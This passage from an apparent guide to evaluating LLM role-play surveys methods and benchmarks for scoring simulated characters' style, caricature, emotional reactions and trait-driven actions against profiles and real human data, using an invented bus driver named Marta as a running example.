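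The lowest scores in the table, from 0.40 to 0.43, are close to this figure, so those models were probably ignoring the persona rather than playing its opposite. By the same reasoning, a score of 0.48 may reflect some real difference between personas. The researchers' check, which shuffles the persona labels, gives about 0.5, but shuffling also lets "same-persona" pairs share a scenario. A simple fix is to compare only conversations from different scenarios.

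A model can also pick up a style from the prompt. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) had a model write blog posts in the style of 50 real bloggers. When the prompt included the opening sentence of the blogger's own post, a judge decided 50% of the time that the model's text could be by the same author, even if the model had no other information about the author's style. With a neutral summary of the post instead, the figure fell to 22%. In Marta's test, the passenger should not talk in short, dry sentences, because Marta may then only be copying him.

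### Short texts and quiet characters

Style is hard to measure from a short text. Sawant used LUAR, a model trained to recognise when two texts share an author, on the bloggers' real posts. Its AUC was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with groups of five. The average post had about 200 words, so a group of five had roughly 1,000. At nine words per reply, Marta would need about 110 replies to produce that much text.

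In *Back in Style*, agents with better-separated personas also drew out longer conversations, but the correlation of 0.79 is based on only five agents. The gain from the new profiles remained when the researchers cut every text to the same length, even at 150 characters.

The personas with the fewest verbal markers did worst. For every model, the Busy Multitasker's conversations were less like each other than like those of other personas. The Tech-Savvy Expert had the same problem. Marta also has few verbal markers, because her style consists largely of what she leaves out, so she could score badly on AUC even if the model played her perfectly. For her, it makes more sense to pool many replies and count a few specific features, such as words per sentence, exclamation marks and unprompted explanations.

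The Social Chatterbox and the Vague Storyteller had the opposite problem: both talked a lot and, with most models, ended up sounding alike.

### When the right rate sounds wrong

A model can produce the specified number of polite phrases and fillers without sounding like a person. In Konnelly and colleagues' transcripts, politeness often became a repeated "Thank you so much!" and hesitation became an "um" at the start of a sentence. Real speakers also hesitate mid-sentence, often when they are looking for a word or about to say something awkward.

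Neither measure penalises a persona for saying "Thank you so much!" in every conversation. AUC may even reward it, because the persona's conversations then share more fragments and look more alike. A word list can also misclassify a phrase. If the list of polite words includes "sorry", then "Sorry, are you deaf?" counts as polite.

A tester can catch repeated phrases by listing those of three or more words that a character uses most often. If Marta says "It's here now" in eight of 30 replies, she has turned a sample line from her profile into a catchphrase. Konnelly and colleagues suggest measuring the variety of a character's vocabulary, or setting rates for particular moments in a conversation. Separate rates suit Marta well because she might be curt with a complaining passenger but talk a little more to Lena, and one average for both would hide the difference.

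### Caricature

Unlike a formula, which repeats a phrase, a caricature exaggerates the whole person. Suppose a passenger asks Marta the price of a day ticket, and she grumbles about officials, fuss and her garden without naming a price. Each remark has some basis in her profile, but together they replace the answer.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) turned this idea into a measure in *CoMPosT*. They define a caricature by two properties. *Individuation* means the text is recognisably different from what an unspecified person would say. *Exaggeration* means it has too much of the persona's typical content and too little about the topic. Individuation alone is not a fault, because Marta should sound different from other drivers.

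The method compares three sets of texts, which GPT-4 wrote in the original study:

1. An unspecified "person" talks about the topic.
2. The persona talks with no topic given.
3. The persona talks about the topic. This is the set under test.

For individuation, a classifier tries to tell the third set from the first, and 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. For exaggeration, a program finds the words that best distinguish the first set from the second. It uses them to draw a line from "all topic" to "all persona", based on numerical representations of meaning, and measures how closely each set aligns with it. If t, p and x are the average results for the first, second and third sets:

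exaggeration = (x − t) / (p − t)

A score of 0 means that the persona talks about the topic as anyone would. A score of 1 means that the persona shows as strongly as it would with no topic at all. With invented values of 0.10 for an ordinary driver on ticket prices, 0.50 for Marta with no set topic and 0.40 for Marta on ticket prices, the score is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.75. No fixed score marks the point where a character becomes a caricature, so the score is most useful for comparing models or prompts.

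Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, mostly defined by a single trait such as gender, race or politics. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. When asked about computers and electronics, for example, the nonbinary persona talked about identity. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, which is another reason to give Marta a concrete situation instead of asking her about "work". GPT-4 is long out of date, but *Shachi* (2025) still includes the measure among its benchmark tasks.

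A low exaggeration score does not rule out stereotypes. The simulated women in the study scored low, yet one of them was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner. The method is also more sensitive to what a character talks about than to how they talk, so it can miss the exaggeration when Marta gives the ticket price but adds the same deadpan joke every time.

A character can be oversimplified and too polished at the same time. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers criticised a simulated child with Down syndrome for long, scripted speech that would suit someone "applying for a job". They also objected that the character was always cheerful, whereas they saw a range of moods in real children.

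### When the two routes disagree

Sawant applied both routes to the same 1,000 imitations of bloggers. A judge read ten of each blogger's posts, listed five style traits and checked which of them appeared in each imitation. A program compared the use of common words such as "the" and "of", and LUAR compared authorship. The three sets of scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement, since five yes-or-no answers about a short text make a crude score. The judge also listed largely different traits when it repeated the task for the same blogger.

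When the model worked from a written style profile, the judge even found more of the listed traits in its texts (54%) than in the bloggers' own posts (43%). Sawant points out that the profile and the judge's list were both made by having a model read some posts and name what stands out. Text written to display those traits will show them more reliably than text a person writes without that aim.

LUAR gave the opposite result. On its similarity scale, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.76 and posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.63. The imitations scored 0.48 to 0.51 against their targets, so they were less similar to the target's posts than a different blogger's posts were on average. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models given writing samples struggle to imitate everyday authors.

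Yet the imitations were easy to tell apart from one another, with an AUC of 0.92. Topic may explain part of this, because each blogger's imitations were about that blogger's own subjects. Even so, the result shows a weakness in comparing simulated characters only with each other, as *Back in Style* does, because eight simulated customers can have distinct voices and still all sound like a language model.

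A gap that LUAR detects may not matter to a listener. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) argues that similarity scores and authorship tests are not enough to judge an imitation, and that a text that fails such a test could still deceive human readers. A training exercise or a game needs a Marta who convinces people, so the judgement of someone who knows how she talks should count for more than the LUAR score.

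Before using either route, the tester should score genuine samples of the character's speech, including the lines held back from the model's copy of the profile. If Marta's own lines get 70 and the model's imitation gets 90, the rubric rewards exaggeration and needs rewriting.

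## Scoring reactions to life situations

When a manager phones Marta and wants her to accept the loss of her job during the call, "Fine. I'll sign it. Ta for ringing" is a bad answer, because in her profile she would not even sign a new rota until she had read it at home. The reply does sound like her, and it gets nothing wrong about Ray, Lena or the number 9.

### Five parts of a reaction

A reaction has five parts, and a model can get some of them right and others wrong:

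- *Appraisal:* what the character takes the event to mean for them. For Marta, the closure means losing her wages nine years before her pension.
- *Emotion:* what they feel, and how strongly.
- *Words:* what they choose to tell this particular listener. How they phrase it belongs to expression style.
- *Decision:* what they settle on.
- *Action:* what they then do. Marta might decide to read the terms first, then sign anyway when someone hands her a pen.

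Characters' words often don't match their feelings. In one scene from *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, the paper behind the RPEval benchmark, Amy longs to marry and hides her envy of people who do. When a friend says she has just got engaged, Amy's expected emotion is jealousy, but her expected words are "Wow, congratulations! I'm so happy for you." A grader who saw only the words would record joy, so the benchmark has the model name the emotion separately.

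The grader also needs an answer key, and the best one depends on the part and the character.

| Answer key | What it suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next in the source text | Emotions, decisions and actions of characters from books or films | The writer picked one of several believable reactions, and the model may remember it |
| A trait stated in the profile | Decisions and actions that the trait settles, such as what a vegan orders | Most traits allow exceptions |
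| The judgement of people who know the character | Appraisal, words and whatever the profile leaves open | People disagree, and their time costs money |

*Character is Destiny* (2024) is an early example of scoring with a source-text key. It asked models to make decisions that characters face in novels and compared the models' choices with what the characters did.

### Matching the emotion in a script

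*EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests emotional reactions using the sitcom *Friends*, because earlier researchers had already labelled each line by hand as angry, disgusted, fearful, joyful, sad, surprised or neutral. The model reads a conversation up to a line by one of the six main characters, then writes that line and names its emotion. The correct answer is the label on the original line. The dataset has 6,510 test items in three-line exchanges and 1,391 in longer conversations.

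A simple count of matches would treat every wrong emotion as equally wrong. The researchers instead give partial credit for near misses. They place each emotion at a point in a space with three axes: how pleasant it is, how agitated, and how much in control the person feels. If the script's emotion is i and the model's is j, the credit is

credit(i, j) = e^(−2d(i, j)) / Σ e^(−2d(i, k))

Here d is the distance between two emotions, and the sum runs over the six emotions other than i. With the published coordinates, a model that plays an angry line as disgusted gets 0.42 credit. Playing it as fearful gets 0.18, neutral 0.15, surprised 0.10, sad 0.09 and joyful 0.05. These credits contribute to an overall score between 0 and 1.

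Joy rightly comes last, but the rest of the order is debatable. If anger were the right answer for Marta, she would score higher for showing no feeling than for being sad, although sadness is a good response to losing a job.

Feng and colleagues compared seven models using two published role-play prompts with the same models given no information about the character. The main result, oddly, is that the role-play prompts lowered the emotion score in all 26 comparisons. In the short exchanges, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.484 without character information and 0.422 or 0.423 with a role-play prompt.

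This may be partly because about 45% of the lines in the short exchanges are neutral, so a model with no character can do fairly well by staying calm. The role-play prompts also made most models exaggerate the differences between characters. When GPT-3.5 played Joey, it mostly chose neutral, joyful or surprised lines and rarely negative ones. Feng and colleagues suggest this comes either from training on human preferences or from profiles that emphasize a character's good points.

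These models are long out of date, but the warning about profiles still applies. Training on real dialogue from the show helped more than a prompt did, raising Llama 3 8B's score from 0.408 to as much as 0.499, but it also made the characters too similar to one another.

Telling GPT-3.5 the character's correct emotion before it wrote each line helped it match the script only slightly better. The similarity in meaning between its lines and the script's rose from 0.230 to 0.289, where 1 would be a perfect match.

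### Asking people what the character would do

An invented character has no script, so RPEval takes its reference answers from a vote. Volunteers on a public website read a character description and a message from someone else, then answered for the character by choosing one of 13 emotions or saying yes or no. They gave 48,687 answers, an average of 5.32 per scenario. RPEval dropped scenarios with fewer than three answers. It kept an emotion only if more than 55% of people chose it, and a yes or no only if more than 70% agreed. This left 2,698 scenarios about emotions and 6,079 about decisions and morals.

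GPT-4o matched the vote on 56.00% of emotions and 71.41% of decisions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 53.11% and 73.86%. The very small Llama 3.2 1B matched it on 40.25% and 29.59%. Random guessing would match about half the decisions, so Llama probably often failed to give a usable yes or no.

The thresholds make the answer key more reliable, but they also remove the scenarios in which people expected different reactions. Voters may still have disagreed about the scenarios that remain. With five voters, an emotion passes with three votes, so the other two may have expected something else, and a model that gives their answer gets no credit.

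For a character like Marta, it is better to keep the disagreement among readers and accept a range of answers. Suppose ten people read her profile and write what she would do when the manager asks her to agree over the phone. Six have her demand a letter, two have her hang up, one has her ask who will tell her regular passengers, and one has her agree. A key based on the majority answer would accept only the letter. A fairer key accepts any answer that at least two people wrote, plus any other answer that fits the profile. The question about the passengers passes because Marta knows her regulars. Agreeing on the spot fails because it conflicts with what she did about the rota in 2023.

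A range of acceptable reactions also needs a limit for each part of the reaction. Marta can be angry, hurt or numb, but not pleased. She can be rude to the manager or barely speak to him, but she can't console him.

### When fans play the character

Another way to find the range is to have people play the role themselves. For *LLMs vs. Chinese Anime Enthusiasts*, Qiu, Pu and colleagues (2025) chose 40 fans from 300 candidates and built a dataset called ChatAnime around 20 anime characters. Twenty of the fans responded in character to 60 everyday problems, such as eating alone in a student canteen, and then to a follow-up. Ten language models did the same. Language models acting as graders picked the five best models, and all 40 fans then rated the replies from those models and from the human role-players, without knowing who had written which and without rating their own.

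The criterion closest to reactions is "behavioural habit", which measures whether the character's behaviour fits their values and usual way of solving problems. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.99 out of 5, human fans scored 3.82, and the other four models scored between 3.50 and 3.77. Only DeepSeek-V3 outscored the fans, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that top models surpass human fans at role-playing.

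The order changed when the raters looked at ten replies at a time and judged how varied they were. The fans scored 3.90, while DeepSeek came last with 2.93. When it played Violet, a former soldier who writes letters for other people, its replies kept expressing sympathy for the user's troubles and then mentioning her job. Each reply is believable on its own, but it is hard to believe in a person who reacts the same way to a late parcel and a failed project. A tester who accepts a range of reactions from Marta should therefore run the same situation several times and check how much of that range appears in the replies.

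### Choices that reveal an unnamed trait

In all these tests, the character only talks. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives models errands to run in character and checks what they do. It has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Each profile comes from a collection of a million synthetic people and includes hundreds of background details, so the trait that matters is easy to overlook. The task never names that trait or mentions a test.

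In one errand, the persona is vegan and needs a meal. The profile is identical in four media:

- *Questionnaire:* the persona answers three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat. All three choices must be vegan, which random picks would achieve 12.5% of the time.
- *Chat:* the persona asks an AI assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant keeps suggesting animal products, such as salmon for just one night. The persona has to keep refusing.
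- *Website:* the persona orders from a mock restaurant, and a program checks the basket and the final order.
- *Desktop app:* the persona clicks through a food-ordering program called QuickBite, and a program again checks the order.

Other tasks test several traits at once. In one, the model plays a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and avoids error handling, and it has to write a function that reads a temperature log. The log may contain malformed lines, which could lead the model to add error handling.

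Code scores 78.5% of the benchmark's 3,865 checks, and a model grader scores the rest. A model therefore gets no credit for a moving speech about animal welfare if there is beef in its basket. Before admitting a task, the researchers ran automatic checks for leaked answers and for shortcuts such as always picking the first option. Human reviewers then looked for problems that a program would miss. Of 3,882 candidate tasks, 1,957 went back for revision at least once.

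The researchers tested 20 models. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which seven of them satisfied every check.

| Model | Questionnaire | Chat | Website | App | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.3 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86.7 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
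| Grok 4.6 | 81.7 | 52.9 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.7 | 46.9 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.7 | 42.0 | 44.3 | not tested | 50.5 |

The best models can let an unmentioned trait guide what they do. Their failures are informative because the models usually still complete the errand. In one example, a persona who distrusts social media has to choose apps for a new phone. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 used the interface without trouble but installed photo-sharing and public feed apps. GPT-6 Sol chose an encrypted notes app and a weather app that asks for few permissions.

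Chat was the hardest medium for 15 of the 20 models, probably because someone in the conversation was trying to change the persona's mind. The median pass rate fell from 81.2% in questionnaires to 49.3% in chat for tasks about food, and from 66.7% to 34.4% for sport, but hardly changed for personal values (86.2% and 87.8%).

This pattern is less serious than it looks, because some exceptions are compatible with the persona's trait. A football fan can agree to watch tennis to be sociable and still be a football fan, whereas a vegan who gives in and orders salmon is no longer vegan. The benchmark tests whether the model follows the stated trait, so a persona that never makes an exception gets a full score. A comparison with real purchases might show that real people make many exceptions.

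Tasks with several traits were harder, particularly for weaker models. GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of single-trait tasks but only 45.7% of those with several. Several checks are harder to pass than one even if they are unrelated, so this gap does not prove that the traits interfere with one another. In most failed tasks, the response still passed at least one check.

The pass rates also leave out runs that broke down for technical reasons. Counting these as failures would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's chat score from 68.2% to 59.2%. A tester who copies this design should report both figures.

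### What a questionnaire can predict

Huang and colleagues compared the four media by running six OpenAI models through the 140 single-trait scenarios that exist in all of them. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the scenarios in each medium, but passed only 64.3% in all four media. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7% in the questionnaire and 37.9% in all four.

Some of this drop is expected, because each added medium is another chance to fail. If Astra's results in the four media were independent, it would pass all four only about 52% of the time. Its actual rate is higher, so a pass in one medium makes a pass in another more likely, though far from certain. Average scores can hide this inconsistency. Astra's scores for the questionnaire and chat differed by a single scenario, yet 27 of the 140 scenarios had different outcomes in the two. Some of these differences are chance, since repeat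 runs of similar models on the same task disagreed 8% to 26% of the time.

In the app, Astra failed 14.3% of the scenarios it had passed in the questionnaire, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30.8% of those it had passed. The app requires the model to read a screen and click in the right place, so errors in using the interface may account for some of these failures. Even so, a questionnaire is not enough for a tester who needs to know what a character will do.

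This questionnaire at least asks the persona to choose a dish. A personality questionnaire is further from behaviour because it asks people to describe themselves. InCharacter (2024) replaces tick-box items with open interview questions based on psychological scales, which gives a grader much more to judge. But the character is still describing herself, so Marta could tell an interviewer that she never signs anything unread and then sign the manager's form without reading it.

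Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, compared traits across different kinds of writing. They gave five models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. Each persona filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions and held short conversations. GPT-4o labelled the trait shown in each piece of writing, such as happy or sad, except in the surveys, which had their own scoring rules.

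The researchers measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if every reply shows the same trait and 1 if the replies divide evenly between the options:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

P(x) is the share of replies that show trait x, and n is the number of options. If eight of ten replies are happy and two are sad, the entropy is 0.72. The entropy doesn't depend on which trait the replies show, so a sad persona whose replies are all happy scores a perfect 0. The researchers therefore also checked whether the replies tended toward the persona's assigned trait.

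Traits were most consistent in surveys, essays and posts. In single questions and conversations, a persona's assigned traits were not significantly more consistent than its unspecified ones. The questions explain much of this result, so it does not show that role-play failed completely. They covered subjects such as music and television, where politics rarely comes up, and the measure treats a reply that shows no trait as random. To test Marta's distrust of officials, for example, a conversation has to include an official.

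### The pull towards kindness

Models also have default reactions. Reusens and colleagues found that their personas tended to be happy, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience unless the instructions or a stereotype pushed them the other way. A persona described as sad came across as sad, but the models had more trouble portraying antagonistic and careless ones.

In one ChatAnime scene, an office worker complains to Gintoki, a sweet-toothed odd-job man, that another department has delivered its data late. Claude Sonnet 4, playing Gintoki, responds like a sensible project manager, asking whether the worker has chased up the department or could start with part of the data. DeepSeek's Gintoki recommends a strawberry parfait. The Gintoki played by a fan has no idea what a data script is and finds the whole thing a nuisance.

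Everyone was instructed to offer comfort or guidance, and a third of the criteria rewarded emotional support, which partly excuses the models' replies. In the next round, the fan playing Gintoki also gave sensible advice, telling the user to take the problem to a supervisor. A rubric for authentic reactions should score helpfulness only if the character is helpful.

The effect is strongest in characters who are supposed to be bad. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested models on 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. A model grader listed every inconsistency with the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

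S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severity ratings, M is the highest severity rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. Including T compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a longer role-play. A villain who speaks six times, with one fault rated 3 and another rated 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
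| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. It reached 0.65 points for Qwen3-Max. This matters for tests in which models play ordinary people, such as customers, patients and bus drivers, who are seldom villains but often look after themselves. They haggle, hold grudges, hide things and refuse favours.

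When playing villains, models often failed by replacing careful manipulation with open aggression. Aggression is easier to write than flattery, and a grader who checks only whether a scheming character is nasty may accept it.

Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but their comparison can't prove it because the villains also come from different scenes and have different traits. Jun and colleagues later rewrote the same characters with different morals, which is stronger evidence that morality makes the difference. They also tried changing only a character's motivations, or only the goals or morals within them. One of these changes had roughly half the effect of rewriting the whole character, so the models seem to have particular trouble with what a bad character wants. The researchers propose strengthening the suppressed traits as the model writes, which requires no retraining,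 and report that this narrows the gap without making the portrayal of good characters worse.

A model playing a nasty character should sometimes stop being nasty. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a game villain who must remain menacing and never admit that this is a game, but must back down at once if the player gives a real safety signal, such as the safeword "lantern". A model can fail by turning into a helpful assistant or by ignoring the player's distress. The grader needs to be told which moments call for leaving the role, or it will mistake a correct exit for a lapse.

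### Three ways for Marta to lose her job

The test begins when the depot manager phones Marta and asks her to agree to the terms immediately. The next evening, he puts a form and a pen in front of her at the depot. This second scene tests whether her actions match what she said on the phone. All three performances and their scores are invented.

- *Performance A.* On the phone: "That's a blow. Can't be easy for you, ringing round. Go on, I agree." At the depot, she signs.
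- *Performance B.* On the phone: "You lying snake. I'm agreeing to nothing. I'll drive that bus through your office." At the depot, the manager apologises. "I overreacted," she says. "Where do I sign?"
- *Performance C.* On the phone: "Nine years short of my pension. Put it in writing." At the depot, she folds the form into her bag. "You'll have it Friday."

Each part gets 0 if it contradicts the profile or is hard to believe, 1 if it is possible but weak, and 2 if it suits this woman in particular.

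| Part | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Emotion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Decision | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Action | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A would score well on expression style because its sentences are short and plain. But Marta's shock lasts only three words before she feels sorry for the manager, whom she has good reason to distrust. She also agrees to terms she has not seen.

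B replaces A's politeness with anger, which is believable, and Marta is right not to agree over the phone. But she resists officials by refusing to sign things, and she dislikes fuss, so threatening to demolish an office is out of character. Her anger also proves shallow, because one apology is enough to get her signature.

In C, Marta recognises what she will lose in the closure, and she handles the form as she handled the rota. C loses a point for emotion because it is hard to tell whether she is angry, hurt or numb. Another grader might give it 2, reasoning that Marta would not let a manager see how she felt.

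Other replies deserve a high score too. Marta could ask, "Who's telling my regulars?" and hang up before he answers. That reply is just as believable as C from someone who has driven the same people home for 24 years, even though it doesn't mention her pension or a letter.

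## Comparing simulated characters with real people

Marta's profile is enough to tell whether she would sign the manager's form, because it records what she did about the rota. It is much less useful for predicting how she would answer an insurance salesman who rings on her day off. She might say "No thanks" or ask the price, and a grader with only the profile would have to accept both. But if real people in her position mostly say no and the model nearly always asks the price, a company that trains a sales agent on the simulated Marta will overestimate how well its pitch works.

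Simulated patients can also fit their profiles without behaving like patients. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) simulates psychiatric patients using 1,193 anonymised hospital records. When the researchers simply put the record in the prompt, the patients' factual precision was 86.1%, but their realism score was only 2.12 out of 5. The researchers then added a step that rewrote each answer to show how the patient's condition affected their manner. Realism rose to 4.12, and precision hardly changed (85.7%).

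A realism score like this still depends on what the grader thinks patients are like. Data from real people is a firmer standard, and a tester can use it in three ways.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge guesses which message a human wrote | Habits that give the model away | Believable replies that are far too common |
| Distributions and correlations in human data | Whether a simulated group varies as people do | Whether the right individuals do the right things |
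| What a real person did at the same point | Whether the model responds as that person did | Private reasons that the model has no way to know |

### Human or simulated?

PALATE tested its trained partners with a comparison of the first kind. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) describes two more. In RealUserSim, a judge compared humans with simulated users based on 7,275 personas from real chatbot conversations. ConvApparel collected 4,146 conversations about buying clothes and trained a program to tell human shoppers from simulated ones. Its simulated shoppers differed from real ones even when instructed to quit if they became too annoyed.

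These tests are good at detecting simulated customers who write like an assistant. They are weaker at judging customers' decisions, because a real customer could also ask "How much is it?" A judge who reads one conversation at a time has no reason to object to the question, even if every simulated customer asks it.

### Human conversation as the target

Many scores treat more as better, so a model can keep gaining points for mentioning its profile or having a distinctive voice after it has gone well beyond what real people do. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4Sim*, instead take human conversations as the target and deduct points for missing it in either direction. Their reference is PersonaChat, the 2018 collection of human dialogues. They measure three things:

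- *Adherence:* a search program reads a persona's description and tries to find that persona's conversation among up to 1,000 others. This becomes too easy if speakers recite their profiles.
- *Consistency:* a program compares short strings of characters to judge whether two texts come from the same persona.
- *Naturalness:* a model checks how well each message follows from the last, and whether speakers contradict themselves or their profiles.

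For consistency and naturalness, the score is

similarity = 1 − |simulated − human| / human

If the human conversations score 0.60 (an invented figure), simulators that score 0.54 and 0.66 both get a similarity of 0.90. Adherence follows the same principle but uses a different formula.

Bao and colleagues compared ten sets of simulated conversations. Qwen3 30B had the highest average similarity (0.951) but ranked sixth for consistency. Qwen3 14B ranked first for consistency (0.976) and ninth for naturalness (0.892). The very small Qwen3 1.7B had a higher raw consistency score than the humans, so a scale that rewards higher raw scores would have ranked it above them.

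Scoring in both directions is worth copying, but PersonaChat is a weak standard of realism. The people in it were also playing roles, each from a description of about five sentences, so the study compares simulated role-play with human role-play. Most of the simulated conversations were about twice as long as the human ones, which may have made their speakers easier to identify. For Marta, recordings of bus drivers talking to passengers would be a better reference. The tester should also report the raw scores, since a similarity of 0.90 doesn't show whether her voice is too faint or too strong.

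### Does a simulated group vary like a real one?

In a hypothetical example, a bus company has records of how 100 drivers responded when a manager phoned to say their route was closing. A tester then has a model play 100 drivers whose profiles match those of the real ones.

| Driver's response | Real drivers | Simulated drivers | Smaller figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on the phone | 35 | 10 | 10 |
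| Asks for the terms in writing | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Hangs up or goes quiet | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Argues | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The smaller figures add up to an overlap of 55 out of 100. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to compare the actions of simulated and real users. Marta answers well by asking for the terms in writing, but a manager who practised on this group would be unprepared for the silences.

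People also differ in the mistakes they make. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 473 adults two personality questionnaires, two decision scenarios and two four-question reasoning tests with tempting wrong answers. Asked how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, for example, many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Four models then took the same tests in seven runs, each with 471 profiles. Each profile described the person's traits, including how readily they question their first answer.

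The models did well on the questionnaires, where the assigned traits explained between 74% and 96% of the variation in their answers. But in all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every simulated person got full marks on both reasoning tests, even when the profile described someone who rarely thinks things over. In the other three runs, 49% to 85% of the simulated people got full marks, compared with under 10% of the real participants.

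An average can hide this problem. On the more established of the two tests, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting wrong answers almost exactly as often as people did. But its scores clustered at full marks, with most of the rest at 0 or 1, as did those of the other two models that made such errors. On the newer test, 69% of people scored between 1 and 3, compared with at most 35% of simulated people in any run.

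A person's scores on the two tests were also far more strongly correlated in the simulations than in real life. In the decision scenarios, which involved a restaurant booking and a medicine, every run overproduced at least 8 of the 15 behaviours the researchers counted by 20 percentage points or more. A company that tests a confusing form on simulated customers like these may well conclude that the form is clear.

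Personas can also become alike. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 invented personas with 26 attributes each, and compared their answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 Americans. They checked whether each American had a simulated counterpart whose answers were about as close to theirs as those of their closest matches among the other participants. Depending on the model, between 6% and 80% of the Americans did. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers.

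Adding more personas hardly helped. The odd mix of invented personas doesn't fully explain the result either, because Qwen3-32B's answers also fell into separate clusters when it received the Americans' own profiles. Variety alone isn't enough, since MiniMax-M2-her gave the most varied answers but matched only 6% of real people.

The models that followed their personas most closely also seemed to exaggerate them. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between personas with high and low levels of a trait, in units of the typical spread within each group. The gap was more than 6 in every model whose answers closely tracked the assigned levels, and 13.7 in Qwen3-32B. Among real people, if a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by only about 4. The researchers point out that psychologists already call a gap of 2 "huge", but that comparison is too harsh, because high and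 low scorers on a trait should differ more than, say, men and women do. None of the models was a leading proprietary one, and those may behave differently.

Longer profiles may not solve the problem. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that richer descriptions made simulated people more like one another, and that personas with only an age and a gender gave better predictions than detailed customer profiles. This matters to a company forecasting how a market will respond, but it is no reason to shorten Marta's profile, because a grader needs those details to score her.

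### What people did at the same point

A stricter test puts the model in a real person's place and compares its next message with the one the person sent. Chen had records of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their son or daughter, and 793 of them paid.

At three points in each sampled conversation, a model read the conversation so far and the parent's profile, then wrote the parent's next message. Another model placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The *depth bias* is the simulated step minus the real one. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" (0) and the simulated parent asked "How much?" (3), a bias of +3.

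| Model playing the parent | Average bias, parents who did not pay | Average bias, parents who paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.396 | +0.092 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek | +0.428 | +0.098 | 0.330 |
| Claude, told it may be uninterested or impatient | +0.098 | −0.187 | 0.285 |

With the ordinary prompt, both models made the simulated parents too interested, especially those who never paid. For this group, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of Claude's. The share of messages that showed a parent considering the service was 21.9% in the real conversations and 40.1% in the simulated ones. Chen describes the match for parents who paid as nearly perfect, but this overstates the similarity, because the same share was 33.7% in their real conversations and 46.6% in the simulated ones.

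The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real replies and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the parent considering the offer. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A sales agent trained on these simulated parents would therefore learn to pitch more than it should.

Chen interprets the last row of the table as a failed fix, because the instruction moved the error from the parents who left to the parents who paid. In Chen's view, the problem was the model's behavior rather than missing information, since it had the same conversation as the real parent. But the real parent also knew their own intentions, which the conversation may not have revealed. If two parents had identical conversations and one had privately decided not to buy, a model that showed interest as often as parents in general would still be too keen for the one who left and not keen enough for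 the one who paid.

The last row fits this pattern. In the service's actual mix of customers, the instruction would cut the average bias from about +0.31 to +0.02, which may be close to the best a model can do without knowing what each parent intends. A tester can state this in the profile, for example that Marta will not buy insurance over the phone whatever the salesman offers. The tester can then use real sales records to estimate how many of the simulated customers should have such a line.

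The study compares messages, so it misses customers who simply stop replying. It therefore doesn't measure whether simulated customers walk away, despite its title. The service is also unusual because parents negotiate for their adult children and often refuse indirectly. No human checked the labels, although labelling with a model from another family gave a similar difference (0.351).

### Planting faults to test the measures

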